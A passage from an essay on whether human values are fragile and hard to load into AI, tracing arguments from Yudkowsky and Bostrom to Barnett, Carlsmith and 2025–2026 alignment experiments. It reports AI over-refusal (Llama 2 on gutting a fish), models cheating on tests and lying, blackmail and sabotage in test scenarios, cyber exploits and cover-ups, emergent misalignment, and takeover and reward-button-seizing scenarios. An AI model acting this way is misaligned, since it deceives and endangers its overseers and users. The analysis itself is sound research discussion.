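A defender of the essay replied that the pump draws on physical chance, which may not match what a person thinks is likely. If the positions of the fire engines already guarantee that no help will come in time, the remaining ways to get her out may all be strange. A third reader answered that the problem would then be a machine that samples from a bizarre distribution, rather than the wish.

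The objection succeeds for rescues, and it shows that the harm comes from combining an incomplete goal with strong optimization. But it is less reassuring about AI. People hope that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, will do things that almost never happen by themselves, such as curing aging, and weak optimization would leave those outcomes improbable. Even in the mild version, the mother ends up dead in a third of the successful wishes, because the wish didn't specify that she should be alive.

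### Extrapolating what people want

If a list of values would be too long to write, programmers could tell an AI where to find them. Yudkowsky (2004) had already proposed this in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He asks what it means to help Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A follows his instruction but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew the relevant facts. In his proposal, the AI would act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", had grown up farther together and were more like the people we wish we were.

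The proposal limits when the AI should act on its extrapolation. Yudkowsky distinguishes "spread", where the extrapolation is unpredictable, "muddle", where a person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance", which is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person's present self. All three should weaken the case for doing something much faster than the case against it. An 80 percent chance that our remote future selves would prize cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand, is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If the uncertainty grows too large, a young Friendly AI should leave the problem open and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

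The AI is supposed to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and leave options open where they don't. It wouldn't simply follow the majority, since a strong and clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60 percent. The proposal therefore depends on how far people's extrapolated wishes would converge, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that they would.

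At that time Yudkowsky thought it was harder to design an AI that would have the goal its programmers intended than to choose that goal. He warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

### The dispute with Bill Hibbard

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky quoted this in a draft book chapter and asked whether the galaxy would end up tiled with molecular smiley faces. Hibbard objected that a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than any human and would not be fooled by a picture.

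Yudkowsky answered in a June 2006 email that the machine would not be fooled. It could easily tell a smiley face from a smiling human, but it might put both in the category it values. He mentioned an old story, possibly a legend, about an army neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Suppose the training examples include human smiles, marked as good, and dogs, cats and boats, marked as bad. The rule "smiling humans" fits these examples perfectly, and so does "anything shaped like a smile". While the machine is weak, it can't manufacture smiley faces, so its trainers never see any to mark as bad. Once it can, the value it places on a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs the trainers' frowns.

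Hibbard replied that people agree widely about what a human is, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify as they do. He had already given up fixed recognition, and since 2004 had proposed that the machine keep learning from people what happiness is. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur, since a machine that values human agreement might prefer tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard found the whole scenario inconsistent because the system was intelligent enough to rule the world but unable to tell a smiley face from a person.

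Hibbard's charge of inconsistency fails, because a machine can know exactly what humans mean by happiness and still have a different goal. But Yudkowsky's argument shows only that the examples don't determine by themselves which rule a machine learns, which is less than he wanted to prove. Every learning system favors some rules over others, and whether a particular system would learn to pick out happy people or smile shapes is an empirical question that neither man could test in 2006.

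Yudkowsky returned to Hibbard's proposal in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), a short conference paper about people who respond to the problem with a simple design they think is enough. He argued that the problem is solvable but not trivial, and recommended "detailed learning of and inheritance from human values" as a basis for further reflection. So he objected to treating a convenient training signal as if it were what people care about, not to machines that learn values.

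### Moral theories and phone numbers

In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, who worked at the same institute as Yudkowsky, argue against the idea that a philosopher could supply the short description of human value that programmers lack. They imagine giving a moral theory to a "Golem Genie", which is enormously powerful and follows its instructions literally. A genie told to maximize pleasure could replace human lives with whatever produces pleasure most efficiently, and one told only to minimize suffering could painlessly kill everyone. They also cite evidence from psychology and neuroeconomics that human motives don't form a neat system.

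This is a strong argument against giving a machine a theory nobody fully believes, though a committed utilitarian can accept the results, much as a hedonist can with Frankena's list. The argument also assumes that the genie maximizes, and a theory that is a terrible goal for a maximizer might still usefully guide an agent that also obeys laws and listens to objections.

The best-known statement of fragility is Yudkowsky's comparison in *Five Theses, Two Lemmas, and a Couple of Strategic Implications*, a blog post from May 2013. He wrote that getting a goal system 90 percent right doesn't secure 90 percent of the value, just as dialing nine of the ten digits of his phone number doesn't reach somebody 90 percent similar to him. The wiki of LessWrong, a discussion forum he founded, has a version in which the caller is trying to reach a friend. Yudkowsky also revised the boredom example. The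 beings in it now have much less boredom than humans instead of none, and they spend most of their resources on one peak experience with trivial variations.

The comparison to phone numbers explains fragility well but isn't evidence for it. Phone companies assign numbers without regard to whether people with similar numbers are alike. By contrast, a letter with a slightly wrong house number will probably reach a neighbor. The comparison also leaves out how the goods combine and how hard the AI optimizes.

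### Bostrom's version

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) brought the argument to a much larger audience. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, calls it "perverse instantiation" when an AI satisfies its goal in a way that defeats the programmers' intentions. An AI told to make people smile could paralyze their faces into permanent grins. If the programmers forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If they switch to making people happy, it could implant electrodes in the brain's pleasure centers, or copy people's minds into computers and repeat a minute of bliss forever.

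Bostrom's examples follow the pattern of the Outcome Pump, in which each repair leads to a new disaster, and the last one is close to the mind without boredom that Yudkowsky describes. Bostrom also answers the objection that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant. He says it might well know, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers had in mind. It would care about their intentions only as a means, perhaps to help it pretend to share them until it was too powerful to stop.

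Bostrom uses the term "value loading" for the task of getting chosen values into an AI as its own final goals. In his main example, a programmer wants the AI to promote happiness, though Bostrom thinks justice, freedom or democracy would raise similar problems. The programmer needs a utility function that ranks possible worlds by how much happiness they contain, but no programming language has a command for happiness. Defining it as enjoyment or flourishing only replaces one human concept with another. A complete definition would ultimately have to be written in terms of mathematical operations and the contents of computer memory. Bostrom compares this to vision, which feels effortless but takes the brain an enormous amount of work.

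A hedonist who thinks happiness is the only good still has no idea how to write it in code, so value loading is hard even if the theory of value is simple. The argument in this part of the book therefore requires only that human concepts are complicated to spell out for a machine, which is a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's thesis. Bostrom goes through several alternatives to writing the goal by hand, including rewarding good behavior, copying human motives, and giving the AI the goal of finding out what its values should be. He considers the last approach promising but unsolved.

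Even a programmer who could load any value into an AI would have to choose one. Bostrom proposes indirect normativity, which means specifying a procedure for finding the right values and leaving the AI to carry it out. He quotes Yudkowsky's definition of coherent extrapolated volition and discusses it at length. His main reason for the indirect approach owes less to Yudkowsky. Philosophers don't agree on any moral theory, past generations made terrible moral mistakes, and ours is probably making some too, so writing down our present convictions could make those mistakes permanent. He also considers telling the AI to do whatever is morally right, or whatever people's extrapolated volition favors among the morally permissible options.

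### Does the book need fragility?

In Superintelligence, Bostrom's case that the default outcome may be a catastrophe relies mostly on the orthogonality of intelligence and goals, the usefulness of power and resources for almost any goal, and one AI gaining a decisive lead. The complexity of human value gives him a reason to expect the AI to have a bad goal, since calculating digits of pi is much easier to program than anything humans care about. An AI with that goal would be a disaster even if value were not fragile, because the goal misses human value by a wide margin.

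Bostrom relies on fragility when he discusses hedonism. Someone certain that only pleasure matters would still have to decide which brain states count as pleasure, whether two identical copies of a mind have twice as much pleasure as one, and how to treat tiny chances of immense pleasure. He thinks a wrong answer to any of these questions could be catastrophic. But he ends the chapter more hopefully, saying the first design needn't be perfect because an AI with sound foundations could notice and repair its own errors. If he is right, small mistakes are fatal only when they damage the AI's ability or willingness to correct the others.

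The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014), in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, disputed that ethical behavior is especially hard to implement. He proposed choosing a group of admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI can't manipulate their opinions, and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Davis meant this only as a minimum standard, to prevent an AI from exterminating or enslaving people. The proposal avoids much of the fragility problem, since an AI can obey a prohibition without finding the best possible future, but it leaves the value-loading problem of making the AI care about the instruction. Like Bostrom's proposals, it also requires an AI that understands people very well.

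The thesis was therefore most effective against hand-written goals, both lists of rules and single principles such as happiness. Yudkowsky and Bostrom used it to argue for AI that learns human values and extrapolates them. It also supports keeping an AI correctable, since people who expect to make mistakes need a way to fix them. But strict fragility also makes learning riskier, because a system that learns almost everything correctly could still miss something essential.

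Carlsmith points out that the argument that AI might take over does not depend on value being fragile. An AI may have reason to seize power whenever its goals conflict with those of the people who could stop it, even if its ideal world would contain much that humans value. Someone who thinks value is robust can therefore still expect a takeover and want to prevent it. Fragility affects how much of the future's value would be lost after a takeover.

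## Do language models that understand human values weaken the thesis?

When Yudkowsky and Bostrom made these arguments, no machine could hold a sensible conversation about right and wrong. Language models, which learn to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, can now do this well. If someone asks a current model to help get his mother out of a burning building, its answer will be about getting her out alive, even if he doesn't say so.

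Three questions are easily confused here. The first is whether a model can represent human values, meaning that it can predict what people would approve of. The second is whether people can use that representation to specify a goal. The third is whether those values guide the model's own actions. For example, a con artist may know exactly what honesty requires, and could write an excellent code of conduct for a bank, without being honest.

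### Barnett's argument

In 2023 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4, a language model OpenAI had released that March, made value specification look easier than Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had expected. His argument was about a function that takes a description of an outcome and rates how good it is, about as reliably as an ordinary person would. Understanding human values isn't enough to provide such a function, because a system that understands them might still lie or stay silent. But anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4 and ask how good it is, and the answers are usually reasonable. Barnett didn't claim that MIRI had predicted AIs would fail to understand human values, though many readers thought he did.

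Barnett had good evidence that MIRI thought such a function would be hard to get. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote in a 2016 paper that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called the scene pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI, and the first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instruction left out other things Mickey cared about.

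By 2023, developers had working methods for turning a model's knowledge of language into the behavior people wanted. In 2022 OpenAI trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on human examples and ratings of good answers. Human evaluators preferred its answers to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Barnett concluded that the complexity of value shows only that an AI has to learn values instead of having programmers write them by hand. That rules out very naive approaches but is little evidence about how hard alignment is.

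### MIRI's replies

Soares replied that he had never used the complexity of value to argue that AIs would fail to understand it. He had warned in the abstract of his 2016 paper that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". He estimated that choosing something worth optimizing for is less than 20 percent of the whole problem, and that most of the rest is getting an AI to aim at any chosen thing.

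His colleague Rob Bensinger had summed up the position years earlier in the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care". Barnett pointed out that the genie in Bensinger's essay does care very much about the exact goal its programmers gave it. So the essay is partly about writing down the wrong goal. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to use language so well before it matched humans at science, and he said this changed some of their models of AI.

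In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* saying that people were misrepresenting the essay as proof that MIRI expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He pointed out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI and that the essay is about the algorithmic complexity of human values. That complexity matters because people would have to get a superintelligence to want something that complex.

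Barnett answered that his argument applied here, because if people have a reliable function that rates outcomes, they only need an AI to care about the function's output, which is simpler to refer to than human value itself. Yudkowsky replied that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because something physical has to carry the ratings. If a human presses a button to approve outcomes, a capable AI may find that it can get the button pressed just as well by drugging the human or building a robot to seize it. Barnett was more optimistic that supervisors could stay in control, since evaluating work is usually easier than producing it and people can use other AI tools to help.

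Yudkowsky is right about what his essay says. But his objection to Barnett is about an AI that exploits its supervision, and the same danger would exist if the AI's intended goal were simple. An AI could seize a button meant to signal the presence of diamonds as easily as one meant to signal human flourishing.

Two participants in the same discussion examined how much the argument depends on complexity. In the first participant's reconstruction, an AI is unlikely to end up with human values because nobody knows how to steer it toward specific values, an unsteered process probably favors simple ones, and human values are complex. The other replied that the conclusion follows even if human values are fairly simple. A goal that takes N bits to specify is one of 2ᴺ possible strings, so even at 100 bits a random draw would hit it only about once in 10³⁰ tries. Complexity makes a practical difference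 only when trainers have partial control. If they could reliably fix 100 bits, they could instill a 100-bit goal but would still miss almost all of a million-bit one.

### Reported values and reflective values

Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "human values". Barnett meant the judgments people give when asked. Soares meant something closer to coherent extrapolated volition, the conclusions people would reach with more knowledge and more time to think. He said it is easy to know that a woman in labor whose car has a flat tire needs an ambulance, but hard to single out concepts that are still good when a superintelligence optimizes for them. He didn't think ordinary humans could do that directly either.

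Barnett found this standard unreasonable, and the 2007 essay partly supports him. In it, Yudkowsky wrote about the judgments "you would make" and a finite message that could describe them all, which sounds like the contents of an ordinary brain. But in 2008 he wrote that no training data could fully mark the boundaries of a category like "good", because people haven't imagined most of the borderline cases and would have to debate them. So the demand for more than everyday judgment is older than language models. In the same 2008 passage, however, Yudkowsky called communicating such boundaries the real problem of Friendly AI, which is hard to reconcile with Soares's estimate that it makes up less than a fifth of the problem.

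Models have therefore made a lot of progress on reported values, but extremal Goodhart is still a problem for reflective ones.

Soares thought the best answer was the indirect one Yudkowsky and Bostrom had proposed, which was to point the AI at what careful people would conclude. He warned against replacing those people with a language model's picture of them, because subtle flaws in how the model imitates human reflection could compound into very different conclusions. When Barnett asked for a prediction, Soares said he didn't expect upcoming models trained only on pre-1990 text to invent anything like coherent extrapolated volition if asked what superintelligent machines should do. He admitted that this would test the relevant ability only tangentially.

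In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, compared the extrapolated volition of Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, with that of a median human. He thought choosing between them would be "a pretty close call" and that he would probably pick Claude. This is one expert's guess about something nobody can observe, but it is far from what the paperclip example would lead one to expect. Hubinger remains very worried about future models.

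### Can values be larger than a genome?

One commenter on Barnett's post argued that GPT-4's grasp of human values should not have surprised anyone who accepted *Thou Art Godshatter*. If natural selection built human values, the instructions for them must fit in the human genome. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 million bytes. The commenter estimated that GPT-4 was about a thousand times larger, though OpenAI hasn't published its size. A model that big has plenty of room for human values, and it would be more surprising if a model much smaller than the genome could represent them accurately.

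This sets an upper limit on how complex human values can be, but the limit is very high. Yudkowsky's example of a specification was 1,000 bytes long, and values could take up a tiny fraction of the genome and still be far too complex to write by hand.

The ceiling also applies only to innate values. People learn much of what they care about from families, languages and religions, and none of that is in their DNA. Even the innate part needs a cell, a womb and years of development to produce a person with preferences. A short description can take an enormous amount of computation to expand, as with the program that reruns evolution until something like humanity appears. And the argument is about how much information it takes to specify values, so it doesn't show whether a slightly wrong copy would be disastrous.

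### The insecure code experiment

An experiment from February 2025 gave some evidence about how models organize their values. Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues took models that already behaved well, including GPT-4o, and fine-tuned (further trained) them on about 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes and not telling the user. When asked about things other than code, the models often said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

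The effect was inconsistent. *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts the rate of misaligned answers at only about 50 percent even on a question about being ruler of the world. In control experiments, training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. So the code alone wasn't responsible, and the effect apparently depended on what writing it implied about the assistant. When the training data contained insecure code only after a trigger, the broader misbehavior also appeared only after the trigger. Training on numbers with bad associations, such as 666, produced some misalignment too.

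Before publishing, the team mixed its real results into a list of possible ones and asked other researchers to rate how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results highly surprising.

Yudkowsky called the result possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. He took it to suggest that the model had linked good things together into one central sense of good and evil, which the training had reversed. If so, training a model to behave well in one area also pushes it to behave well in others, and people might get useful work out of fairly capable AIs before anything goes badly wrong. But he didn't think it changed the eventual outcome. He compared today's models to someone who has memorized a million routes through a town without forming a map of it. He expected a more capable AI to separate its knowledge, its planning and its preferences, after which good behavior in one area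 would no longer be linked to good behavior in others.

Alex Turner, by then at Google DeepMind, considered the result bad news. He already believed that good behavior generalized well, so he learned only that a narrow fault could spread so far.

Both reactions are relevant to fragility. If models learn values as a bundle, training is less likely to accidentally leave out a single value, such as boredom, but one bad lesson can damage the whole bundle.

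Yudkowsky and Soares later judged the experiment encouraging, but only slightly. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they explain why they think it matters little for superintelligence. They doubt that the model's internal direction for "goodness" matches actual goodness. It might give too much weight to social approval and too little to uncomfortable truths, so steering the world as hard as possible in that direction could turn out badly. They cite an exchange in which Meta's Llama 2 refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish.

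Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a model can have a concept of goodness without being guided by it. ChatGPT will say that nobody should encourage a psychotic person's delusions, but it has encouraged such delusions itself. Light training can make a model profess virtue or vice, and they think the important question is what determines which role the model takes on.

The fish example is weaker evidence than the ChatGPT one. Developers can see and correct excessive caution in an early model, and such caution shows little about what would happen under extreme optimization. ChatGPT's actions differed from what it said, which is direct evidence that a model can understand human values without acting on them.

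### Teaching a model the reasons

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which it uses in training. An earlier version listed standalone principles, while the new one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight. Anthropic gives safety this priority because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values.

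Bostrom thought a programmer would have to define happiness in terms of mathematical operations and computer memory. The constitution can use ordinary words because the model has already learned what people mean by them, so the complexity is in the model and the document only has to refer to it. The constitution also prioritizes oversight, as one would expect from a company that took fragility seriously and didn't trust itself to get the values right.

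In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how well training of this kind carries over to new situations. They trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and put each one in a fictional workplace where it could reach its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then measured how often each version did so.

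| Training material | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of resisting very similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the assistant also reasons about its ethics | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face their own dilemmas | about 1% |

The last row is the most interesting because its material is quite unlike the test. The human faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. This material also used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the row above. The quality of the reasoning mattered too. The rate was 19 percent without the last step of preparation, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader audit of its behavior than models trained on scenarios like the test.

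In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a reward.

These results weaken the case for a strict division between knowing values and acting on them, since teaching a model more about why some actions are better changed what it did. But they are far from showing that Claude's values are right or that they would hold in every situation. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, which suggests that they hadn't fully adopted the character. Kutasov and colleagues also write that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose catastrophic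 actions.

Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less encouraging account from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reported that Claude and other AI systems had directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and had tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. His account is consistent with *Teaching Claude Why*, where training on examples close to the test also failed to carry over to the broader audit. The better methods in that study worked on Sonnet 4 and smaller models, while Lindsey was writing about much more capable ones.

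### Do an AI's values have to be exactly right?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods produce AIs with a complicated mix of strange drives that happen to lead to good behavior in training. At least one of those drives is likely to be open-ended, so the AI could always satisfy it slightly better with more matter and energy, and a superintelligence would take them from us.

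A 2026 essay on LessWrong comes close to the opposite view, arguing that language models have proved alignment tractable. It divides the problem into choosing values, loading them, keeping them from being erased, and making sure they apply well across many situations. It argues that loading has gone from impossible to partly solved, which lets people study the other parts. The essay doesn't call alignment solved, because users can still trick models into misbehaving, and today's models face an easy version of the problem in which they only have to stay aligned for the length of a conversation. The argument is convincing about loading the values people report, but less convincing about keeping those values from being erased, because a few years of experience with limited systems can't settle much about that.

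Carlsmith challenged the book more directly in *How Human-Like Do Safe AI Motivations Need to Be?* (November 2025), written shortly before he joined Anthropic. He accepts for the sake of argument that value is fragile under extreme optimization, but he denies that a safe AI needs long-term goals that anyone would be happy to see optimized that hard. He wants AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks this leaves much more room for error.

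His main example compares an AI that cares about honesty with one that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behavior in training. If honesty keeps the first AI from lying to gain power, schmonesty may well do the same for the second, because the two concepts only need to agree on the dangerous choices the AI faces. Similarly, an image classifier can recognize cats reliably even if the image it would score as most catlike looks odd. He thinks refusing to do wrong is more like recognizing cats, because the AI uses the concept to rule out actions, not to search for whatever fits it best.

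Carlsmith also questions the comparison with evolution. Unlike early humans, who had no concept of genetic fitness, language models learn what honesty and helpfulness mean very early in training, so those concepts can shape their motives. And he thinks people who count strange behavior by AIs as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the many times models behave well in unfamiliar situations.

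Carlsmith's reply accepts that value is fragile but denies that disaster follows. Safety then depends on the AI consistently refusing to do harmful things. An AI pursuing a difficult goal may find a harmful route that its scruples don't cover, or give those scruples too little weight when the stakes are high. Carlsmith raises both problems, and he considers it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs smarter than humans to turn down power. The cyber exploits that Lindsey mentions are failures of this kind of restraint, though on a far smaller scale.

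Further training may also make models less human. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety* raises this doubt about reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Suppose a model reasons about as well as a person with an IQ of 160, and training keeps reinforcing the better of its attempts. Hardly any human writing shows how someone far beyond that level would think, so imitation offers less guidance as the model improves, and the model may lose the character it learned from people.

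The record so far is mixed. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, points out that early models with a lot of this training cheated on programming tests and lied, but he still thinks the problem looks increasingly solvable. However, models are getting harder to check. Lindsey reports that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so their written reasoning reveals less about why they act as they do.
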